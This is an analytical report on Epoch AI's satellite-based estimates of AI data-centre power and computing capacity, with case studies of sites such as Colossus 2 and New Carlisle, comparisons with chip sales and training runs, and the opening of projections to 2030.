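The 2025 catalogue relied mostly on what owners chose to publish. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is harder to hide, because nearly all of that power turns into heat and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI uses satellite images of this equipment in its database of AI data centres, which grew from 13 American sites at its launch in November 2025 to 99 sites in several countries by the end of November 2026.

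### Finding a site and dating its construction

Most leads come from news articles, company announcements, social media and other databases. Epoch AI's researchers learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from the New York Times. They knew only the county, so they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, found large buildings, and recognised the design from Amazon's campus in Indiana. They find other sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft data centres they came across while looking for a nearby part of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio.

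Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses a size threshold of roughly 100 MW of IT power at completion, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and includes planned sites only once construction has started. Data centres look much like warehouses from above, so the researchers look for cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation.

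Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are blurry but frequent, so the team can use them to date when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less, and the team has few of these for any one site. By October 2026 it had five for New Carlisle, the latest from early June. Permits and company statements fill some of the gaps. For the rest, the team uses rules of thumb, such as assuming that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete.

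### From cooling equipment to IT power

The researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Cooling equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies, so its capacity is somewhat higher than the IT power. The cooling overhead accounts for this difference. The peak PUE is again assumed to be 1.2 or 1.4.

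A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well this can work. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

Where the team had another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. These comparisons slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted it using the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be as little as half or as much as double the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, though the team has not seen errors that large in practice.

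Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a site listed at 1,000 MW, that range is about 710 to 1,400 MW.

Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which work by evaporating water. They discovered the mistake because the model's estimate of 1.5 GW was far too high for a building of that size.

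Permits provide a separate check. Backup generators run on diesel and pollute the air, so their owners normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Backup capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly have backup for much less than their peak. For Abilene, in Texas, six sources gave figures from 139 to 190 MW for the facility power of each building, and the team settled on 147 MW.

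### From power to computing capacity

To convert power into chips, the researchers divide by the power each chip needs once its share of the other equipment is included:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking inside the server. IT overhead, set at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside the server. The number of chips then gives the site's capacity in H100-equivalents.

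This calculation depends on the chip type, but owners rarely disclose which chips a particular building contains. The team usually assumes that a site contains the chips its owner was acquiring about three months before it opened. For example, it would assume that a Google building that opened in early 2026 contains a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs.

A wrong guess about a site's chips can affect the estimate of its computing capacity more than an error in its power does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, records an example from 6 November 2026. The team lowered its power estimate for Huawei's site at Wuhu, in China, by 1%, from 199 to 197 MW. But it cut its estimate of computing capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, because it no longer thought the site contained mainly Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

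Efficiency also differs widely between American sites, from about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt at New Carlisle to 1,400 at Lake Mariner, which has Google's newest TPUs. Mistaking one site's chips for the other's would make an estimate of computing capacity wrong by a factor of almost 1.8, even if the power estimate were perfect.

### Colossus 2, step by step

The estimate for Colossus 2 is better than most because SpaceX published chip counts and power figures in its IPO filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows how the team used these figures.

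| Date | Chips added | Server power added | Total server power | IT power (total × 1.14) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 210 MW | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 430 MW | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 MW | 830 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

The filing refers only to "compute power", which the team took to mean the power of the servers, so they added 14% for the rest of the computing equipment. Each chip counts as about 2.53 H100s.

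"GB200" can mean a single GPU, but NVIDIA also uses it for a unit that contains two. Epoch AI has found that people in the industry usually mean single GPUs when they quote such numbers, and it counted them that way. Counting each GB200 as two GPUs would double the site's estimated computing capacity.

Images helped date each stage. In September 2025 the site had 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, which roughly matches the 239 MW the team believes was running a month later. By June 2026 the visible cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Both are within about 10% of the 946 MW calculated from the filing.

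In January 2026 Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but satellite images showed that this was an exaggeration. Tom's Hardware reported that only 350 MW of cooling capacity was visible in them. The Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that such images are useful as an independent check on what companies publish. Its author had worked on the Epoch AI project, so the study is not an outside assessment of the method.

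By the summer, Epoch AI's estimate was probably too low rather than too high. According to *SpaceX* (Heffernan, 2026), the company's quarterly report put the combined power draw of its installed GPUs at 1.4 GW on 30 June. Epoch AI estimated 946 MW for Colossus 2 and, in *Colossus 1*, 340 MW for the older site. Without the 14% added for other equipment, these total about 1.13 GW.

Musk's own chip count could explain the difference. In September, Heffernan reports, Musk put Colossus 2 at 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, which is 110,000 more chips than the database had. At the power per chip in SpaceX's filing:

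- Colossus 2 servers: 210 MW + 4 × 220 MW = 1,090 MW
- Colossus 1 servers: 340 MW ÷ 1.14 ≈ 298 MW
- Total: about 1.39 GW

That matches the quarterly report and implies 1,243 MW of IT power at Colossus 2, almost exactly the 1,246 MW that Epoch AI now lists. The filing gave "at least" 220,000 chips and "over" 400 MW, and the team used both minimums. If all the installed chips were running by the end of June, the team's estimate for that month was about a quarter too low, still within the stated factor of 1.4.

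### New Carlisle, where the cooling is out of sight

Amazon's buildings at New Carlisle use outside air for cooling and have no large cooling units to count in satellite images. Epoch AI therefore took the power figures from permit applications and used images only to determine when each building began operating. Its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists seven buildings running by June 2025, with a combined 398 MW of IT power, or about 57 MW each. Four more began operating in December 2025 and another five in March 2026.

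In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said in an interview that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. The team found that this number was consistent with seven buildings, which supports its power figure and dates.

The most recent increase, from 910 to 1,037 MW, is less certain. The team counted buildings 17 and 18 as of October 2026 without an image that showed them complete. In the latest image, from June, the generators and cooling around them were still under construction. The team assumed that builders finished the roofs in January, added the usual five months, and allowed four more for the remaining work.

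### The record since August 2024

The table lists each site that set a record for computing capacity or IT power. Capacity data come from Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis, and power data come from its September analysis. The last row's capacity comes from the site's own entry because the June analysis still listed it as a forecast. A dash means the site did not set a power record on that date.

| Date | Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Record IT power |
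|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 80,000 | 237 MW |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 | – |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 | 398 MW |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 | – |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 | 626 MW |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 | – |
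| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 | 910 MW |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | – |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |

Five companies held the computing record in less than two years. The 2025 catalogue does not include Google's Papillion system, which is at the top of the table. The catalogue's leader for June 2024, Meta's cluster, had less than a third of the capacity that Papillion had two months later. Papillion may not have worked as a single machine, but Google was much closer to the lead than its public statements suggested.

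### Computing capacity: doubling every seven months

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the record up to May 2026 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. That is faster than the catalogue's 2.5 times a year, but the estimate covers a different period and follows only the largest site.

The method description mentions ten past records, but the current data table has nine. A line fitted to those nine matches the published line, growing 3.3-fold a year from about 93,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024.

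There are so few points that each one affects the rate somewhat. Leaving out Papillion lowers it to about 3.1, and leaving out both of Prometheus's records raises it to 3.5. There is some reason to doubt the Prometheus records. Epoch AI credited the site with 760,000 H100-equivalents in May, but in a late November version of its database, Prometheus was not in the top five, and Google's site at Pryor, Oklahoma, was fifth with 637,000. Epoch AI must have cut its estimate for Prometheus to below that number. Days later Prometheus was back in the top five with 770,000.

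The researchers also tested how much errors in the individual estimates could change the growth rate. They expect a record-holder's capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth, and its date within three months, 80% of the time. For other sites, on which they have done less work, they allow a factor of 1.5 and six months. (The factor of 1.3 is tighter than the 1.4 they give for IT power in general, even though most capacity figures are calculated from power. They justify it by the greater amount of public information about record-holders.)

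They then ran 1,000 simulations, each time randomly changing every site's capacity and date, picking out the record-holders again, and fitting a new line. In the middle 90% of runs, the growth rate was between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, a doubling time of five to ten months.

This range extends much further above 3.3 than below it. Re-selecting the record-holders favours sites whose capacity the simulation happened to raise. This probably inflates the later records more than the early ones, because the database has many more large sites in 2026 than in 2024. The team calls the range illustrative and does not treat it as a confidence interval.

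The record has stayed close to the line since then. Extended to the end of November 2026, the line reaches 1.43 million H100-equivalents, and the database then listed Colossus 2 at 1.475 million. But the agreement is partly luck. If SpaceX already had 550,000 chips running there in June, the record was then about 1.39 million, while the line was at 830,000.

### Power: doubling every ten months

The record for IT power has grown more slowly. Epoch AI fitted a line to the six power records and found growth of 2.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7. At that rate the record doubles every ten months, with an interval of eight to thirteen months. New Carlisle set three of the six records, twice by breaking its own.

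The simulations for power gave growth of 1.5 to 2.9 times a year, a range mostly below the main estimate. This time the team kept the same six record-holders in every run to avoid the upward bias. But random errors in the dates weaken the link between date and size, which flattens the fitted line and biases the growth rate downward. The ranges for power and computing capacity therefore aren't comparable, and the gap between them makes the two trends look further apart than they are.

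Dividing the growth rate of computing capacity by that of power gives an efficiency gain of about 1.4 times a year at the record sites. Much of this gain comes from starting with Papillion, whose older TPUs provided only about 340 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Colossus 1, a month later, provided 720. From Colossus 1 to Colossus 2 today, the figure rose by 65% in a little over two years, or about 1.25 times a year.

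### Which site is the largest now

New Carlisle ranked first by power for about six weeks. Epoch AI raised its figure for the site to 1,037 MW on 19 October 2026. New Carlisle was still ahead of Colossus 2 (946 MW) in the ranking of 6 November and in a late November version of the database with 96 sites. The version with 99 sites ranks Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 MW.

The 99-site version is the later one. Tesla Mag's *Colossus 2 doublera « d'ici 30 jours »* (2026) reports that on 6 December Musk replied to a post that listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and cited Epoch AI's directory.

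| Site | IT power, 96-site version | IT power, 99-site version | H100-equivalents, 99-site version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | under 473 MW | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The ranking by power is uncertain. If the estimates have independent errors of the size the team expects, there was only about a 60% chance that New Carlisle used more power than Colossus 2 in early November, and there is about a 70% chance that Colossus 2 is ahead now. Colossus 2's lead in computing capacity is much more certain. Using the factor of 1.3, the chance that it has more capacity than Abilene is about 90%.

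### Coverage and sites abroad

The database has grown quickly, but it still includes less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

| Date | Number of sites | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| March 2026 | – | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | about 99 | 46% |

Epoch AI estimates coverage by dividing the capacity of the sites it tracks by the total capacity of all AI chips sold. In March 2026, this was 5.2 million out of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. For the first row, it divided 2.5 million by 15 million, which is closer to 17%. The latest figure has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

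The missing capacity came to 15 million H100-equivalents in March, more than twenty times what New Carlisle had when it set the record that month, so it could include many sites. Most of it is probably in smaller data centres, because the team looked for the largest sites first, and those attract the most press coverage and need the most permits. As with the catalogue, low coverage therefore distorts totals more than it distorts growth rates.

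Epoch AI is more likely to miss a record-holder outside the United States, where permits are often harder to obtain and it has spent less time. DayOne Nusajaya, a site in Malaysia, ranked fifth in the world by power in the 96-site version of the database, with 473 MW, but in June Epoch AI could not identify who owned or used its chips.

### Installed chips and working chips

Cooling equipment shows how much computing a site could support, but not whether the chips have arrived, whether they have power, or how hard they are working. In January 2026, Colossus 2 had about 350 MW of cooling, but Epoch AI believes only 239 MW of computing equipment was running. Thermal images from drones can help because working equipment is warm, but Epoch AI has them for only some sites.

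Power supply is a particular problem in Memphis, where SpaceX has relied on gas turbines. At the end of November 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Musk said this would add almost a gigawatt, but Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that the utility did not confirm the amount or say how much was available immediately. Skidmore adds that it is unclear how much of SpaceX's capacity in the area is running and how much is installed without power.

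In September, Musk said that another 440,000 chips would be working at Colossus 2 by November. Together with the 550,000 already there, they would bring the site to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The database lists 1.475 million, which is too low to include most of the additional chips.

### One site or one training cluster

A satellite image can't show the network between buildings, so the largest data centre is not necessarily the largest training cluster. Training one model across several campuses is still uncommon, according to Epoch AI, and developers have not yet done it at the largest scale.

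Where analysts draw the boundary can change which site comes first. The newsletter datacenterrichness, in *Data Centers 2026*, describes a ranking by SemiAnalysis in which the top two places go to groups of Google campuses, one around Omaha and the other around Columbus, Ohio. Epoch AI lists these campuses separately. In November 2024 its estimates for the Omaha area were:

- Papillion: 80,000 H100-equivalents
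- Omaha: 65,000
- Council Bluffs, across the river in Iowa: 38,000

Google's campuses around Omaha together had 183,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 1, the record-holder at the time, had 100,000. If counted as one site, the campuses would have held the record until xAI doubled Colossus 1 in February 2025.

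## Chip sales, training runs and why published growth rates differ

Leading systems grow by a factor of 2.5 a year in the 2025 catalogue, while the largest site grows by a factor of 3.3 a year in the site database. Both datasets miss many large machines. Analysts can check these rates against chip sales and training runs, which they can estimate without finding every machine.

### How Epoch AI counts the chips

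Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI takes the company's reported quarterly revenue, divides it between chip models, mostly using NVIDIA's comments to investors, and then uses estimated prices to work out the number of chips. For the last quarter of 2023, the database lists 422,000 H100s and H200s, which cost $10.6 billion at its assumed price of $25,000 each.

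The evidence for other chip designers is weaker. Epoch AI infers Google's numbers largely from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. It is least sure about Amazon, which few analysts follow closely. The database lists the same figure, 125,000 Trainium2 chips, for every quarter of 2024, although large sites such as New Carlisle set a minimum for the total.

Most of the 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction. The database counts all chips that designers have delivered, including those not yet installed and those since retired. It leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras and Intel.

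The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the first worldwide total on 8 January 2026. Data from later that month total 16.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the power of the chips alone at over 10 GW, and Epoch AI estimates about 30 GW with servers, cooling and other overheads.

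Stanford University's AI Index 2026 has similar figures, but they are probably not independent of Epoch AI's. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that the index gives 17.1 million H100-equivalents, 11.8 GW for the chips and 29.6 GW in total. The total is 2.5 times the chip power, which matches Epoch AI's overhead factor. Business Today describes the 29.6 GW as power in use, but Epoch AI's method gives the power all the chips would need if they ran at full load at the same time.

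### Growth in chip sales

Epoch AI fitted a line to the logarithm of the computing capacity sold in each quarter since 2022. It found that this capacity grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months (the 90% confidence interval for the annual factor is 2.7 to 4.1). The table gives totals from the underlying data for the third quarter of each year.

| Third quarter | H100-equivalents sold, NVIDIA and Google | H100-equivalents sold, all five designers | Number of chips sold |
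|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 (NVIDIA only) | – | 221,000 |
| 2023 | 394,000 | – | 660,000 |
| 2024 | 1,015,000 | 1,361,000 | 2,254,000 |
| 2025 | 3,169,000 | 3,892,000 | 2,702,000 |

The figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, so the total jumps when they are added, which affects the growth figure of 3.3. Epoch AI expects the effect to be small because it estimates that the three companies made up less than 10% of production in early 2024. However, its own table shows them with 25% of the computing capacity sold in the first quarter of that year. A line fitted to the 15 quarters up to September 2025 gives growth of 3.9 times a year for all five designers, but 3.5 for NVIDIA and Google alone.

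The other problem instead lowers the estimated rate, because the table includes only part of the sales from the last quarter of 2025. Adding that quarter to the fit lowers the rate for all five designers from 3.9 to 3.4, so the published 3.3 probably includes it. The true rate for the period could easily be 3.5 or a little more, which is still within the published interval.

The newest estimate is lower. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Juniewicz and You reported on 29 October 2026 that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly 6 times in 2023, when NVIDIA was rapidly increasing sales of the H100. The long-run figure of 3.3 times a year therefore averages that surge and the slower growth since.

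Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Buyers may also be between chip generations, since NVIDIA had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Such transitions can change quarterly figures abruptly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That was about 2.5 times Google's total in the third quarter of 2025, in line with the longer trend.

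Recent growth has come mainly from better chips. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the number of chips sold rose by only 20%, while their combined computing capacity rose 2.9-fold and their rated power roughly doubled.

This also helps clear up a common confusion between chips and H100-equivalents. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world has about 20 million AI chips, a number that Epoch AI expects to double every nine months. The number of physical chips is growing much more slowly, so the figure almost certainly refers to H100-equivalents.

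### The total stock and what it can do

The 2.5 and 3.3 figures are for new sales. The total stock, meaning all chips sold so far, grows at its own rate. If sales kept growing by the same factor, the stock would eventually grow by that factor too. But after a surge in sales, the stock's growth takes time to settle at the slower rate that follows.

In the January data, the stock grew by a factor of 3.5, from 3.6 million H100-equivalents in mid-2024 to 12.6 million in mid-2025. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the stock grew by a factor of 2.6 over the next year. This implies a stock of about 33 million in mid-2026, provided Epoch AI has not greatly revised the mid-2025 figure.

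The capacity of the same chips grows much faster when measured in a different unit. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI model works as an agent on long tasks. It accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as raw speed. By this measure, world capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

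The main reason is NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's. One GB300 has about 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H200, but in the index it counts as eight times the capacity for this work. In a test with a model called Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput, according to the article. The 4.6 figure is modelled, so the gain in actual service could be smaller or larger.

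### Why the largest site can grow faster than the total

The largest site's capacity grows faster than the world total when its share of that total rises.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | World total | Site's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 5.0 million | 2.0% |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 12.6 million | 2.4% |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | about 33 million | 3.4% |

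The largest site grew elevenfold over this period while the world total grew 6.6-fold, so its share of the total rose by a factor of 1.7. If Colossus 2 already had the larger number of chips that Musk later gave, its share in June 2026 was about 4%. All these shares would be somewhat higher if the total excluded chips not yet installed.

The total depends on how many chips manufacturers can make, but each company decides how many of its chips to put at one site. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents would fill more than three sites the size of Colossus 2, but Google has spread them over many campuses. A company that wants to train a very large model can instead concentrate its chips, so the record site size can rise quickly even in a year when world chip sales grow slowly.

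This can't continue indefinitely, because no site can hold more than all the world's chips. Epoch AI makes a similar point about Anthropic and OpenAI, which have been able to expand their computing faster than the world total because other companies were using most of the chips. Once the top developers have a much larger share, their growth will depend more closely on total production.

### Are the systems keeping pace with training runs?

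The second check compares the size of AI supercomputers with the computation that developers use to train their largest models. Pilz and colleagues calculated the performance each training run needed:

Performance needed = total operations ÷ (training time in seconds × 0.40)

The 0.40 is the team's assumed utilisation, the share of their peak speed that chips achieve during training. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so a developer needs a machine whose peak speed is 2.5 times the speed the training run reaches. When the team did not know how long a run lasted, they estimated its length from the general trend.

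The performance needed for the largest training runs grew by an estimated factor of 3.4 a year between 2019 and 2025. The performance of the leading company-owned systems, measured in the fastest number format each chip offers, grew by a factor of 3.0 a year. The p-value for the difference is 0.18, so the data are consistent with equal growth but do not establish it. If both fitted rates were exactly right, the performance needed for the largest runs would have roughly doubled relative to that of the leading systems over the six years.

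As with the power formula, a constant error in the utilisation would not affect the growth rate, but a change over time would. The performance needed grew about 3.7 times a year if utilisation fell from 50% to 30% during the period, and about 3.1 times a year if it rose from 30% to 50%.

The two trends also agree with a separate estimate of training compute, the total number of operations in a run. For the leading company systems, the number of chips grew 1.83 times a year and the speed per chip 1.65 times, while the largest training runs became 1.4 times longer:

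1.83 × 1.65 × 1.4 ≈ 4.2

That matches the 4.2-fold annual growth (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9) in training compute that Pilz and colleagues cite for the largest models from 2018 to 2024. The match suggests that the catalogue's growth rate for company systems is about right, despite its low coverage.

The study also found that the largest company systems consistently had about ten times the performance the largest training runs needed. The calculation leaves out experiments before the final run, which used part of that surplus, and companies also use their systems to serve customers. The choice of precision may also exaggerate the surplus. If a developer trained with 16-bit numbers on H100s, the machine's usable peak was half its 8-bit peak, so the surplus was fivefold rather than tenfold.

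### Training data from 2026

Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. If training runs still get 1.4 times longer each year, the computing performance they need grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Dividing the ends of the interval by 1.4 gives a range of 2.9 to 4.3, which includes the growth rate of 3.3 for the largest site.

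The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Colossus, as it stood in March 2025, would need 73 days to complete it at 40% of its 16-bit peak. If the run lasted 100 days, Colossus had only 2.7 times the performance needed, even by its faster 8-bit peak, so the tenfold surplus does not apply to every large run.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so this record is well over a year old. Colossus 2 could now repeat the run in about five days at 40% of its 8-bit peak. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would by now be almost ten times the size of Grok 4. Developers may well have trained models that large without publishing the figures, or they may be using more of their new capacity for other work. The public data don't show which, so the comparison with training runs is much better evidence for the years up to early 2025 than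 for 2026.

### From 2.5 to 3.3 times a year

The catalogue's growth rate for the largest machines, 2.5 times a year, is not directly comparable with the site database's 3.3, so the difference may not mean that growth has sped up. The catalogue's main figure includes government systems, uses 16-bit performance and starts in 2019. The site database measures 8-bit performance, starts in 2024, and its record-holders all belong to companies.

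Pilz and colleagues also published results for company systems and for 8-bit performance. They started the 8-bit trend in July 2021, once 50 systems in the catalogue supported that format.

| Leading systems in the catalogue | Growth in performance per year | Growth in number of chips | Growth in speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners, 16-bit, from 2019 | 2.54 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| All owners, 8-bit, from July 2021 | 2.60 | 1.69 | 1.54 |
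| Companies, 16-bit, from 2019 | 2.69 | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| Companies, 8-bit, from July 2021 | 3.17 | 2.14 | 1.48 |

Leaving out the government systems alone raises the rate from 2.54 to only 2.69, and switching to the 8-bit trend alone raises it to only 2.60. Doing both raises it to 3.17, with a 90% interval of 2.78 to 3.61, which includes 3.3. This closes about 85% of the gap to 3.3 on a logarithmic scale.

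The number format explains little of this difference. For company systems, speed per chip grows at almost the same rate in both formats, while growth in the number of chips rises from 1.82 to 2.14 times a year. The format doesn't change how many chips a machine has, so that increase must come from the later starting date and the different set of machines. Company clusters were already growing by about 3 times a year before the site database began.

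The power figures support the same conclusion. Power grew 1.95 times a year across all leading systems in the catalogue and 2.16 times a year for company systems (interval 1.98 to 2.35). Epoch AI's rate for the record site is 2.3 (1.9 to 2.7). For company systems ranked by 8-bit performance since July 2021, the catalogue's rate is 2.57 (2.26 to 2.93). With the later starting date, an apparent acceleration in power becomes a slight slowdown, but neither is statistically clear.

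The catalogue's figures are for facility power and the site database's are for IT power, but this difference has little effect on the growth rates.

### How the start and end dates change the rate

The simplest growth rate uses only the first and last record-holders. For Summit in January 2019 and Colossus in March 2025, 6.17 years later, the 16-bit peaks give:

(1.98 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3.46 × 10¹⁸)^(1 ÷ 6.17) ≈ 57^0.162 ≈ 1.9

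The result changes greatly with the choice of endpoints.

| First record-holder | Last record-holder | Total rise | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, January 2019 | Meta GenAI 2024a, June 2024 | 7 times | 1.4 |
| Summit, January 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | 57 times | 1.9 |
| Sunway OceanLight, June 2021 | Colossus, March 2025 | 33 times | 2.5 |
| Frontier, June 2022 | Colossus, March 2025 | 14 times | 2.6 |
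| Colossus, March 2025 | Colossus 2, November 2026 | 7 times | 3.2 |
| Summit, January 2019 | Colossus 2, November 2026 | 420 times | 2.1 |

(The rows for Colossus 2 use its H100-equivalents, since its chips have the same advantage over the H100 at 16 bits as at 8.)

Moving the end date from June 2024 to March 2025 raises the yearly growth factor from 1.4 to 1.9, so most of the rise since 2019 seems to come from a single jump. However, some of this jump probably reflects a gap in the catalogue, which leaves out Google's Papillion site. If Papillion's chips have the same performance relative to the H100 at 16 bits as at 8 bits, the record had already grown by a factor of about 1.75 a year between Summit and August 2024, and Colossus then raised it by a factor of 2.5.

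Summit's early lead explains most of the gap between the endpoint growth rate of 1.9 times a year and the fitted rate of 2.5. At 2.54 times a year, performance rises about 310-fold in 6.17 years. If Colossus were exactly on the fitted line, the line would be at 6.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in January 2019, less than a fifth of Summit's performance.

Starting dates affect the chip data too. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019. That is well below the factor of 3.3 for sales since 2022, but it covers a longer period and a single designer, and it measures the installed stock instead of new sales.

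### The effect of sample size and record-holders

A line through the catalogue's five record-holders gives growth of 1.8 times a year, or 1.5 without Colossus. The catalogue's rate of 2.5 times a year is a steadier guide to how leading systems grew, because it is fitted to 57 top-ten systems and a single machine has much less influence on it. The site database's rates are less stable because they are based on only nine records for computing capacity and six for power.

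Counting only record-holders can raise or lower the measured growth rate. From 2019 to 2022 it lowered the rate, because Summit stayed in the lead while the machines below it improved. Since 2024, several companies have been competing for first place and the record has risen quickly.

Estimates of growth in training compute also depend on the sample. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models had grown up to 9-fold a year since June 2017. For the largest language models alone, growth slowed to about 5-fold a year, and for the largest models of all kinds, it was about 4-fold a year since 2018.

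The table below lists the published growth rates. The rates for catalogue systems and for the performance needed for training runs come from Pilz and colleagues, and the other rows come from Epoch AI. Intervals are 90% intervals unless marked otherwise, and a dash means no interval is available or precision does not apply.

| Unit | Yearly factor | Interval | Precision | Period | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
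| Peak performance | 2.54 | 2.35–2.74 | 16-bit | January 2019–March 2025 | 57 catalogue systems that entered the top ten |
| Peak performance | 2.69 | 2.47–2.92 | 16-bit | January 2019–March 2025 | Leading company systems in the catalogue |
| Peak performance | 3.00 | 2.76–3.27 | Fastest available | January 2019–March 2025 | Leading company systems in the catalogue |
| Peak performance | 3.17 | 2.78–3.61 | 8-bit | July 2021–March 2025 | Leading company systems in the catalogue |
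| H100-equivalents at one site | 3.3 | 2.3–5.1 (simulated) | 8-bit | August 2024–May 2026 | Nine site records |
| Facility power | 1.95 | 1.77–2.15 | – | January 2019–March 2025 | Catalogue systems that entered the top ten |
| Facility power | 2.16 | 1.98–2.35 | – | January 2019–March 2025 | Leading company systems in the catalogue |
| IT power at one site | 2.3 | 1.9–2.7 | – | August 2024–June 2026 | Six site records |
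| H100-equivalents sold per quarter | 3.3 | 2.7–4.1 | 8-bit | 2022–2025 | Up to five chip designers |
| H100-equivalents sold per quarter | 2.5 | – | 8-bit | 2024–2026 | Worldwide chip sales |
| H100-equivalents in the total stock | 2.6 | – | 8-bit | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | All tracked chips sold so far |
| Performance needed for training | 3.4 | – | – | 2019–2025 | Largest known training runs |
| Total operations per training run | 5 | 4–6 | – | Since 2020 | Leading language models |

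## Projections to 2030 and how they have held up so far

If the growth rates in the 2025 catalogue continued until June 2030, the leading AI supercomputer would have two million chips, contain about $200 billion of hardware and need 9 GW of power, roughly the output of nine nuclear reactors. Its peak 16-bit performance would be 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, a hundred times that of Colossus in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues published these numbers to show what the trends imply, but doubted that a single campus could get that much power. Twenty-one months of the projection period have passed, enough to compare its early part with real sites.

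### The extrapolation, year by year

The calculation starts with Colossus and, for each year, multiplies its performance by 2.5, its number of chips by 1.6, its power by 2.0 and its hardware cost by 1.9.

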